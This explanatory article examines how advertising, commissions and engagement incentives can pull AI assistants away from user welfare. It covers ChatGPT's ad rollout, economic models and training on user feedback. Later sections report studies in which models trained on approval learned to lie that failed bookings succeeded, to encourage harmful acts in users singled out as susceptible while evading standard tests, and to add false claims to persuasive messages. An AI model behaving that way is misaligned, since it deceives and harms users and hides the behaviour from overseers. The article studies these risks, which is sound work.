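# Conflicts between engagement or advertising revenue and user welfare in AI assistants

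## How AI assistants are funded

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are chatbots that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The company that runs an assistant pays for the computing power and electricity used in every answer, yet most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Companies cover the cost with subscriptions, contracts with businesses, advertising, commissions on sales and investors' money. Some of this income can grow even while the assistant serves its users worse.

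Suppose a user asks an assistant for a flight from Chicago to Denver on Friday morning. Two suitable flights leave within half an hour of each other, one for $180 and the other for $240. The airline with the more expensive flight pays the company that runs the assistant $10 for each booking, and the other airline pays nothing. If the assistant recommends the more expensive flight and the user books it, the user spends an extra $60 and the company gains $10. The user will probably never notice, because the recommendation reads the same whether or not the airline paid the company. The security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist raise the same worry about airlines and hotel chains in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026).

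The $60 is a loss of user welfare, meaning how well the assistant serves a person's considered interests, including money, health, accurate beliefs and relationships. Welfare can differ from what someone clicks on or enjoys at the moment, and from engagement, which is measured product use such as messages sent, time spent and return visits. A company can count engagement every day at almost no cost, but it has no similarly inexpensive way to count how many users ended up on the right flight.

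The company in the example has a conflict of interest even if the assistant always recommends the cheaper flight. A conflict of interest exists whenever an adviser would gain from giving advice that is not the best for the person advised, whether or not harm follows. A contract or price list is enough to show that one exists. Showing harm is harder because it requires finding out what the assistant would have recommended without the payment.

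A payment can influence the answer through the system prompt, which is the set of instructions that the assistant's operator gives the model (the trained program that produces the text) before the conversation. The user usually does not see these instructions, and the operator could add a line telling the model to list the paying airline first. Preference training influences answers earlier and less directly. The developer adjusts the model towards answers that people score highly, or that a second model, built to predict people's ratings, scores highly. If raters favour answers that agree with them, the training strengthens agreement, even if nobody at the company intended it. An advertiser can also pay for a labelled advertisement below the answer without changing the answer itself, which is the arrangement OpenAI describes for ChatGPT.

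### What each source of income rewards

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells consumer subscriptions at $8 a month (Go), $20 (Plus) and $200 (Pro), according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). A subscriber pays the same fee for ten messages a month as for several hundred, so extra messages add to the company's costs but not its revenue. Renewals do bring in more money, which gives the company an incentive to increase retention, the share of users who come back after a set period.

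Subscriber retention tracks user welfare more closely than time spent does, because people tend to cancel services that disappoint them. But even in ordinary cases, retention can be a poor measure of welfare. A company records a lost customer when someone subscribes to prepare for a language exam, passes it and cancels, although the assistant served them very well. It also counts a renewal as a success when the person renews out of habit or because the assistant always takes their side in family quarrels. Removing advertisements does not remove the incentive to retain users whether or not they benefit. Subscriptions also give a company a reason to keep the free version noticeably worse than the paid one.

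Businesses mainly pay for AI assistants in two ways. An employer can buy an assistant for its staff, or a software company can connect its own product to a model through an API and pay by use. Business buyers compare suppliers and check invoices, so they are better protected than most individuals. But the buyer and the user are often different people. For example, a retailer that builds a shopping assistant on another company's model wants sales, and it writes the system prompt. The model's developer earns its usage fee whether or not the purchase is good for the shopper.

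A company's advertising incentives depend on how advertisers pay. When OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, it charged $60 per thousand views and asked for a minimum commitment of $200,000, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. Under this pricing, the company earns more when people have more conversations in which an ad can appear. By the end of August, most campaigns paid per click or used bids optimised for outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Under those terms, a view that doesn't lead to a click or purchase is worth little, and the valuable users are those who are about to spend money and who act on the ad.

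Advertising makes some conversations worth far more than others. Colin Fleming, OpenAI's enterprise marketing chief, put the share of weekly users who show "commercial intent" at 20%, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. A company that knows this share has a reason to raise it, for instance by making the assistant better at shopping questions than at others. It could do so without changing what the assistant recommends.

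A commission is a payment for each sale, like the $10 in the flight example. It gives the company the most direct incentive to shape the answer, because the company earns from the recommendation itself. The incentive also depends on the terms. If every airline paid the same $10, the company would have no reason to prefer one flight to another, but it would still have a reason to favor flying when a train or a video call might be enough. Commissions have already affected web search, where Schneier and his co-author count sites that exist only to send shoppers to Amazon for a commission among the things that have degraded Google's results.

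Investors have no stake in any particular answer an assistant gives, but their funding can push a company to seek revenue that does put pressure on answers, such as advertising. Their money lets the company serve people at a loss for years. In return, they reward whatever they take as a sign of later profit, which for a consumer product mostly means more users and rising revenue. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in January 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* presents the need to justify that valuation as the likely reason for the turn to advertising. By October the company was also trying to raise revenue ahead of a possible stock-market listing, according to a Reuters story carried in 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026).

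### The arrival of advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling" and had on another occasion objected to ads in ChatGPT on aesthetic grounds alone. According to The Decoder, he also warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people which product to buy or where to go on holiday.

OpenAI was nevertheless working on advertising by late 2025. On 2 December, Altman paused that work in a "code red" memo so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT against growing competition, chiefly from Google. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads and published the principles it meant to follow. The central one is answer independence, the promise that ads do not influence the assistant's answers. The company also promised to label ads, keep conversations private from advertisers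 and let users switch off personalisation.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test is limited to logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, and more expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI chooses ads partly by the topic of the conversation, and it excluded health, mental health and politics from the start.

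Within six weeks, ChatGPT's advertising business had more than 600 advertisers and had passed $100 million in annualised revenue (about $8 million a month, projected over a year), according to the Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in late March, and in May it opened a self-service tool for small businesses to buy ads. On 11 August it launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A week later it announced, in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), that ads would launch in 31 European countries the following week.

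On 31 August 2026 OpenAI reported an annualised run rate of $1 billion, ten times the March figure, and ads in more than 40 countries. That day it also extended self-service buying to India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* put the number of countries above 60 on 23 September. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers that had run campaigns since the launch. The advertiser total is cumulative, so the number of active advertisers may be much lower. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 20,000 advertisers for late August. It also gives a total of 83 countries, which is inconsistent with its September figure of 63, since adding 26 makes 89.

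At August's rate of $1 billion a year, ChatGPT's ad revenue comes to roughly a dollar a year for each of the more than one billion people who used it each week that month. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. The average understates revenue per ad viewer, because many of those people lived in countries without ads or had plans that exclude them, but correcting for this would still leave a wide gap. In January the *Financial Times*, citing an unnamed person close to OpenAI, reported that the company expected "low billions" from ads in 2026. At the August rate, the last four months of the year would bring in about $330 million, so that forecast depended on much faster growth in the autumn. Google's advertising business takes in about $265 billion a year.

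### Other companies' positions in December 2026

Google, which has the most to gain from advertising in assistants, put ads first into AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, and then into AI Mode, a chat-like version of search. It kept them out of the Gemini app, its direct rival to ChatGPT. When the trade magazine *Adweek* reported in December 2025 that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in the app in 2026, Dan Taylor, the company's vice-president for global ads, denied it. 9to5Google's *Google says there are ‘no plans’ to put ads* (2025) quotes Taylor as saying that there were "no current plans" to add them. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said at Davos that OpenAI's move into advertising felt early and that perhaps it needed the revenue.

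Google's position had shifted by the end of the year. DeepMind advertised for an engineering director to build ads into the Gemini app. The job involved using several messages in a chat to recognise what a user might want to buy. After the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, asked Google about the listing, Google changed the job title but not the duties, according to Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, also notes that the new title is less explicit.

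Dergarabedian calls the plan a break with Google's public privacy commitments, which goes further than the evidence. Google tells users on its privacy page for the Gemini app, updated on 26 October 2026, that their chats "are not being used to show you ads" and that it will clearly communicate any change. This does not rule out future ads, and a job listing does not prove that Google has begun to show them. The listing does show that the statement "no current plans" held for about a year.

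Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, promised to remain ad-free and ran a Super Bowl commercial in February 2026 that appeared to mock OpenAI's advertising plans. The table gives the latest dated evidence for each product, and the older entries may be out of date.

| Product | Position on advertising | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | Carries ads | January 2026, Goldman |
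| Google AI Mode | Google has tested ads | 7 December 2026, Horne |
| Google Gemini app | Google does not use chats to show ads | 26 October 2026, Google |
| | Google is hiring a director to build ads | 7 December 2026, Horne |
| Microsoft Copilot | Carries ads | January 2026, *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* |
| Amazon Rufus (shopping assistant) | Carries ads | January 2026, *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* |
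| Perplexity (AI search) | Began experimenting with ads in 2024 | January 2026, *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* |
| Anthropic Claude | Anthropic promises no ads | February 2026, Axios |

### The case for advertising

The main argument for ads is that they pay for access. An estimate from early 2025 found that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan. If that share still held in August 2026, some 950 million people a week were using ChatGPT without paying, and many of them live where $20 a month is a serious expense. OpenAI says ads help keep the free and low-cost plans fast and reliable and improve their quality. Without ads, people who cannot pay may have a weaker assistant, only a few messages a day, or no assistant at all. An answer about a tenancy agreement or a child's homework is still useful to them with a grocery ad under it, and any fair account of user welfare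 has to include that benefit.

OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT's free plan turn off ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day. The company also says ads can be useful, because people often use ChatGPT to compare options and may discover a product they would otherwise have missed. This is plausible for someone choosing accounting software, but much less so for someone who did not come to buy anything.

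It is unclear how much free access ads pay for. ChatGPT was free for more than three years before its first advertisement, funded by investors and paying customers. The claim that ads pay for free access therefore assumes that this arrangement could not have continued, or not at the same quality. That may well be right, given what the models cost to run. But OpenAI has announced its ad income without the cost of the free plan, so outsiders cannot tell whether ads cover most of that cost or little of it. There are also other possible sources of funding. Schneier and his co-author propose assistants that public agencies would build and offer to everyone, though they also leave open whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can survive on subscriptions alone.

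The argument also depends on the ads staying roughly as they are. A labelled box below an independent answer does users little harm in return for free access, but a paid recommendation would do much more, and users could not see it. The Decoder points to Google Search and YouTube as products where advertising began harmlessly and grew under the pressure of quarterly results. OpenAI has already made considerable changes to the advertising around its answers. It began testing "business-sponsored agents" with some American advertisers in September 2026, and in October it introduced a visual format with product images, described in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). In its August milestone post, OpenAI also promised to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT, and repeated its February promise that advertising does not influence the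 answers.

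## When a company gains by serving its users worse

Google's founders saw a conflict between advertising and good answers before their company sold its first ad. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) describes the search engine they built as doctoral students at Stanford and includes an appendix on advertising. One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that sold ads to phone companies would struggle to justify that result to its advertisers. They expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

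In their other example, a major search engine did not show a large airline's home page to people who searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad tied to that search, and a better engine would have made the ad unnecessary. An advertising-funded company can therefore profit from poor results even when it favours no one. The same could happen with an assistant, because a firm whose product the assistant already recommends has less reason to pay for an ad below the answer.

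These are two anecdotes from people who were building a competitor, and they don't show that anyone hid the airline's page on purpose. Brin and Page also accepted that some advertisers would always buy ads, such as those with something genuinely new to sell. The appendix explains why a company might produce bad results but doesn't measure how often companies do so. Brin and Page's remedy was a competitive, transparent search engine in the academic world, but Google built its business on advertising.

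### What a company can measure

Users can also lose out when no advertiser is involved. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some better than others. Its example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. When two activities compete for the same hours, a bigger reward for the measured one draws effort away from the other. An employer who cares about both may do better to pay a flat salary.

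A product team at an AI company is in a similar position to the teachers. It can raise return visits by making answers more accurate or by making conversations more flattering. If managers count return visits but not correct answers, the team has a reason to choose whichever method takes less effort. The problem disappears when the same work both raises return visits and helps users, as when an engineer fixes a bug that crashes the app.

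In its advertising principles, OpenAI promises not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the company has declined to reward one easily measured thing. In *Advertising Will Change AI* (2026), a post for the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, dfewer offers a cynical reading of the promise, in which the company will optimise for retention, then conversion, then revenue per user. The promise does not rule out any of these.

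Even a company that wants only to please its users can misjudge what they want if it infers this from what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, a person looks through a series of items, such as posts or videos, and has two "selves". The reflective self decides whether to start a visit and knows when it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts to each item and, if the item appeals to it, moves on to the next one before the reflective self can stop. The model uses four quantities:

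- v is the average value of an item while the reflective self still wants more.
- W is the value of doing something else instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item keeps the impulsive self going.

The expected length of a visit is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items, and the user's expected net benefit is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the user wanted. The second covers the rest, when each item provides no value and reduces the user's net benefit by W. The table applies the formulas to an invented case with v = 2 and W = 1.

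| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat compulsive | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| The most users will put up with | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

A company can lengthen visits from five items to ten by making its content more interesting or by making it more compulsive. The first change doubles the user's benefit, while the second eliminates it, and the company can't tell from visit length alone which has happened. If it makes the content even more compulsive, the user expects to lose by visiting and stops coming, so visit length drops from ten items to zero without warning.

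Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only p, the compulsiveness of its items, the setting that maximises visit length always leaves the user with no net benefit. The same is true when more compulsive items are also more valuable. Some extra compulsiveness can then be good for the user, but a company that maximises visit length keeps increasing it until the user's net benefit is gone.

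The company in this model sells no ads and wants its users to be happy, so the result also applies to an ad-free assistant if its developer treats usage as a sign of welfare. A company whose revenue grows with usage has a further reason not to look for that mistake. The model fits a video feed better than an assistant, because someone who has to type the next message has more chances to stop. It also assumes that people correctly predict how a visit will go, which is why their benefit never falls below zero. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to stop using the product could end up worse off than without it.

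### When a commission outweighs the user's benefit

When someone pays for a recommendation, the company has to weigh the payment against what it loses by giving worse advice. Suppose an assistant can recommend either of two products. Product A gives the user $20 of benefit after its price and pays the company nothing. Product B gives the user $5 of benefit, and its seller pays a $12 commission. Let λ be the future revenue, from renewals, return visits and word of mouth, that the company keeps for each dollar of benefit it gives the user.

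Recommending A is worth 20λ to the company, and recommending B is worth 12 + 5λ, so the company gains by recommending B when λ is below 0.8. It gives honest advice out of self-interest only if it eventually gets back at least 80 cents of every dollar of benefit to users.

If a poor recommendation made a ChatGPT Plus subscriber 5 percentage points more likely to cancel, the company's expected loss would be $12 of the $240 annual fee, just enough to match the commission. Few people are likely to cancel over one mediocre purchase. The company has even less to lose with a free user, since the commission would be worth about 12 years of ChatGPT's average ad income per user at August 2026's rate. A company that earned commissions regularly would have more to lose, because it would also miss out on future commissions from a user who left.

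So far the example assumes that every user notices the worse advice. Suppose instead that only a share d of them notice, and the rest behave as if the advice were good. The company then loses λd dollars in future revenue for each dollar of lost benefit. Take a company with λ = 2, which gains a lot from satisfied users. If everyone notices (d = 1), recommending B costs it $30 in future revenue and earns $12, so it recommends A. If one user in five notices (d = 0.2), B costs it only $6 and still earns $12, so it recommends B. The company switches to B once fewer than 40% of users notice.

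The worse recommendation is hard to notice because the user never sees product A. Someone who buys B gets $5 of benefit from it, may be content, and cannot tell that a better recommendation was available. The company can also influence d by making paid recommendations less conspicuous, which can raise its profit just as finding a seller who pays more can.

The example leaves out legal penalties and the scruples of the people who run the company, both of which favour recommending A. It also treats the commission as fixed, but the seller of B may well offer more than the seller of A, because an honest assistant would recommend A without a commission.

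### Who gains when ads pay for part of the service

Companies such as OpenAI sell a range of plans, and ads on one plan can affect people on another. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a company without competitors that publishes a menu of plans and keeps to it. Each plan has a quality q, a price T and an ad load α between 0 (no ads) and 1 (the maximum). Each additional unit of quality costs the company more than the last. Users differ only in θ, how much they value quality, which the company cannot observe. A plan is worth θq(1 − δα) − T to a user, where δ is the share of quality that a full load of ads destroys.

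In this model, ads can reduce quality because sponsorship can make the advice worse or harder to trust, and because users who worry about privacy may withhold details the assistant needs. The model also assumes that ads earn more when the service is better, since a capable assistant learns more about what someone wants to buy. Ji and colleagues base this assumption on what Google, Microsoft and OpenAI report about their ad systems, but acknowledge that those reports do not establish it.

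Without ads, the half of users who value quality least get no useful service. The company could cover the cost of serving many of them, but if it offered a good cheap plan, it would have to cut the premium price to keep its best customers from switching down. Ad revenue can make the cheap plan worth offering anyway.

The formulas show who gains from this. With the values that Ji and colleagues use to illustrate the comparison, including δ = 0.6, users divide as follows, from those who value quality least to those who value it most:

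| Share of users | What they get when the company adds ads | Compared with subscriptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | No useful service, full ads | Unchanged |
| 42% | Useful service, full ads | Better off |
| 18% | Lower quality, some ads | Worse off |
| 15% | Same quality, no ads | Worse off |

The users in the last row lose even though their service has not changed. The plans just below theirs now have ads and lower quality, and because these users have a worse alternative, the company can charge them more. This supports OpenAI's claim that ads widen access, but it also means that some of the cost falls on people who never see an ad. Within the range of values the model covers, ads always increase the combined welfare of users and the company, even where users as a group lose.

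Limiting the ad load changes all of these plans. A complete ban, which a US Senate bill proposes for minors, is a limit of zero. With a cap, ads reduce the quality of each answer less. The cheaper plans become better alternatives, which forces the company to offer premium users a better deal. But a cap also cuts the ad revenue that made it worthwhile to serve users on the cheapest plans.

Ji and colleagues give an example in which a moderate cap on ads works best for users. Consumer surplus, the total benefit to users minus what they pay, is 0.032 without a cap, 0.042 under a ban and 0.049 when the cap is 78% of the maximum ad load. The moderate cap thus gives users 55% more surplus than unlimited ads and 18% more than a ban. As the limit tightens from there towards a ban, surplus first drops because people on the cheapest plans lose their service. Once most of them have lost it, further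 tightening mainly helps everyone else, and surplus rises again.

That example makes the extreme assumption that a full load of ads destroys 90% of the assistant's quality. When ads do less harm, a cap can hurt users. Ji and colleagues prove that slightly limiting a previously unlimited ad load lowers consumer surplus whenever some users are still getting no useful service. Under their other conditions, it always lowers consumer surplus if a full load of ads destroys half the quality or less. A labelled box below an unchanged answer probably does much less damage than that. The model therefore supports a cap most strongly for hidden paid recommendations, which OpenAI promises not to sell.

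Nobody has measured δ for a real assistant, so the model cannot be used to work out what cap, if any, would suit ChatGPT. It also assumes that the company delivers the plans it has announced, although users would find it hard to check whether sponsors had influenced an answer. Finally, it compares ads with a subscription business that survives without them, but some companies may be unable to survive on subscriptions alone.

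### When the most profitable design is also the best one

The value of λ in the commission example was an assumption. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, derive something similar from how users behave over time. In their model, each time a non-subscriber asks a question, the company decides whether to show an answer with ads. The user then reads the answer or goes elsewhere. Each ad-free answer the user reads makes them more likely to stay and brings them closer to subscribing, while each answer with ads makes them more likely to leave for good. The company does best to show ads only when they bring in more revenue now than they cost it later.

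Zhang and colleagues simulated 300 users over 20 rounds, running each set of conditions five times. Among users who strongly disliked ads, a company that always showed them earned 1.40 (in arbitrary units), one that never did earned 8.42, and one that followed the best mixed policy earned 9.19. Among users who tolerated ads, the figures were 1.41, 2.27 and 3.65. Even among these users, the best policy gave ad-free answers to 87% of non-subscribers. These results suggest that a patient company would use ads sparingly, but they depend on values the researchers chose. For instance, simulated subscribers never cancel, which makes gaining one very valuable.

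Zhang and colleagues also prove that the most profitable policy is the best one for the company and its users together whenever showing ads is sufficiently more profitable than not showing them, or the reverse. They conclude that profit and welfare can conflict only when the company would earn nearly the same with or without ads.

The word "sufficiently" limits this result to very large differences in profit. In the simulations, a dollar in the next round is worth 95 cents now. At that rate, the proof applies only if the difference in profit is more than 40 times the most that a single answer can help or harm the user. If one answer can be worth $20 to the user, like the recommendation of product A, the difference would have to exceed $800. Profit and welfare may still agree below that level, but the proof does not show that they do.

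The model also omits the case where λd matters most, in which a company steers users without their noticing. Users in the model respond to ads they can see, and the ads do not change what the assistant recommends. Hidden steering would not drive users away in the same way.

### Whether competition and reputation are enough

An assistant that gives bad advice should lose users to a better one, and there is some evidence that this pressure restrains companies. Competition from Google delayed OpenAI's work on ads in December 2025, though it did not prevent them. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, stronger competition also pushes a company towards ad-free answers, partly because the model assumes that such answers gain more long-term value as competition grows. The competitors in the model are only a more attractive alternative for users and make no decisions about ads themselves.

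Reputation can protect even users who don't notice a bias, because one journalist or researcher who exposes it can warn everyone else. Brin and Page describe the search engine OpenText, which was reported to be selling companies the top places in its results. The news caused an uproar, and OpenText ceased to be a viable search engine.

But they expected the market to tolerate subtler bias. A search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and lower those of competitors, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Bias in an assistant is even harder to detect, because two people who ask about the same product may get different answers for good reasons. Users may not notice it either. In a chatbot experiment cited by Ji and colleagues, the 179 participants struggled to identify the ads. OpenAI's promise of answer independence makes getting caught more damaging, but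 dfewer calls it a marketing pitch, not an obligation. It deters the company only to the extent that someone can check whether it is kept.

Users who do notice must also be able to leave. Trying another assistant takes a few minutes, but someone whose assistant has learned about their work and family over two years gives up more by switching. If moving would cost a person $50 in time and lost convenience, they may put up with three recommendations like product B, at a loss of $15 each, before they leave. dfewer expects an advertising-funded company to keep quality just high enough that users don't leave in large numbers. dfewer also claims that such a company's interests never align with its users' interests for long. The commission example does not support so strong a claim, since honest advice is more profitable whenever λd is above 0.8.

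Competition can both strengthen and weaken a company's incentive to give good advice. It makes dissatisfied users more likely to leave, so bad advice loses the company more money. But it can also force prices down, and a company that expects to earn little from a user next year has less to lose by taking a commission today. More competitors therefore do not guarantee better advice, especially if they all need the same advertisers' money.

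Switching to another assistant helps users only if the company behind it has different incentives. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, which gives users such an alternative if Claude suits their needs and they can afford the version they want. Users can also avoid ChatGPT's ads by upgrading to Plus or accepting fewer free messages, but they stay with OpenAI, which earns more from those who upgrade.

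## How engagement enters the training of a model

A company that earns more when people come back can end up with a model that flatters them, even if it never tells the model to do so. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, ask for another answer, keep writing or stop, and return later or stay away. Developers can train the model on these reactions or use them to decide which version of the model to release. In both cases, later answers become more like the ones that people reacted to well.

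OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it to imitate ideal responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight developers give each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

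Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer scores 8 on the developer's main training signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval has a weight of w, the totals are 8 + 5w and 6 + 9w, so the flattering answer scores higher when w is above 0.5. A developer who raises the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would train the model to flatter users, even without intending to.

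Users' behaviour can reach the model by three routes:

- Training on engagement: the developer rewards replies after which people keep writing or come back.
- Training on approval: this is preference training, based on users' ratings or their choices between answers. Approval is not engagement, but people tend to return to an assistant whose answers they like.
- Selection by usage: the developer gives finished versions to different groups of users, a procedure called an A/B test, and releases the version with the best usage figures.

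A developer that chooses between versions of a model by how much people use them can favour flattery, even if the training used no data from users. If two versions are equally accurate but one happens to be more flattering, and flattered people return more often, the developer will choose the more flattering version.

### Training for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), the company's researchers openly set out to keep people talking. They started with a chatbot built on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels and other literature. They then trained a much smaller model to predict from past conversations how users would react to a reply. Each time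 a user wrote, the chatbot produced four possible replies and the app sent the one that the smaller model scored highest. This method changed which replies users saw without changing the chatbot itself.

The researchers tested the chatbot with each of three versions of this second model and without any. Each group had at least 10,000 new users, and the test lasted 30 days.

| What the second model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
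|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would have stayed for 30 days anyway, a 30.3% increase raises that to about 13%. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. In separate tests of conversation length, the largest increase was 70%.

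Predicting whether the user would keep writing produced the largest increase in conversation length but the smallest increase in retention. People often ask for a different reply because the first one was poor, so avoiding replies that prompt such requests may have made the chatbot better. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off, and their figures cannot distinguish people who enjoyed the app more from people who found it harder to leave.

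The gain in conversation length also grew by about 11 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training examples, with no sign of levelling off at 24 million examples. The developer of an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could collect far more.

### What models learn from approval

Training a model for user approval can reward harmful answers, because some people approve of answers that harm them. Approval may still seem a safer target than conversation length, since people can mark down an answer that wastes their time. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from user feedback. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained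 it on the simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted encouragement. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, such as starting to smoke. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

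The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training favours this behaviour because it earns the most approval. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of honest advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98 approvals, one that encourages everyone gets two, and one that can tell the groups apart gets all 100.

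The model could do this because each conversation included background on the user, and the background described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the researchers removed these direct descriptions. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, while an assistant that remembers past conversations can have a lot of information about its user.

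Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Adding conventional safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and made subtler attempts to put the user off. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before, so a company relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

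The researchers designed simulated users who would reward harm, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how much of it real users give. They acknowledge that their scenario involving harmful choices was unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed the problem, but even these are small by late-2026 standards.

A year later, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win customers, votes and attention. A Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people compared two messages at a time and explained their choices. The researchers trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred, and in one version also taught it to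 predict the simulated people's comments on the messages. They then tested the models on new material and used GPT-4o to look for false claims.

The table gives the results for that version. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had not made a model's messages more persuasive.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
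|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The largest increase El and Zou report was 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. GPT-4o still detected no false claims in most messages.

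The link between winning and deceiving is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Llama gained more attention on social media while making fewer false claims, and Qwen made more false claims in sales but gained almost no customers. The training rewards whatever the audience prefers, whether or not it is a false claim. Nobody in the study bought anything, but when real people compared product descriptions by Llama, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing to people.

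### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a major assistant is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 the company had hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues questioned why that mattered. By the time of the update, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI.

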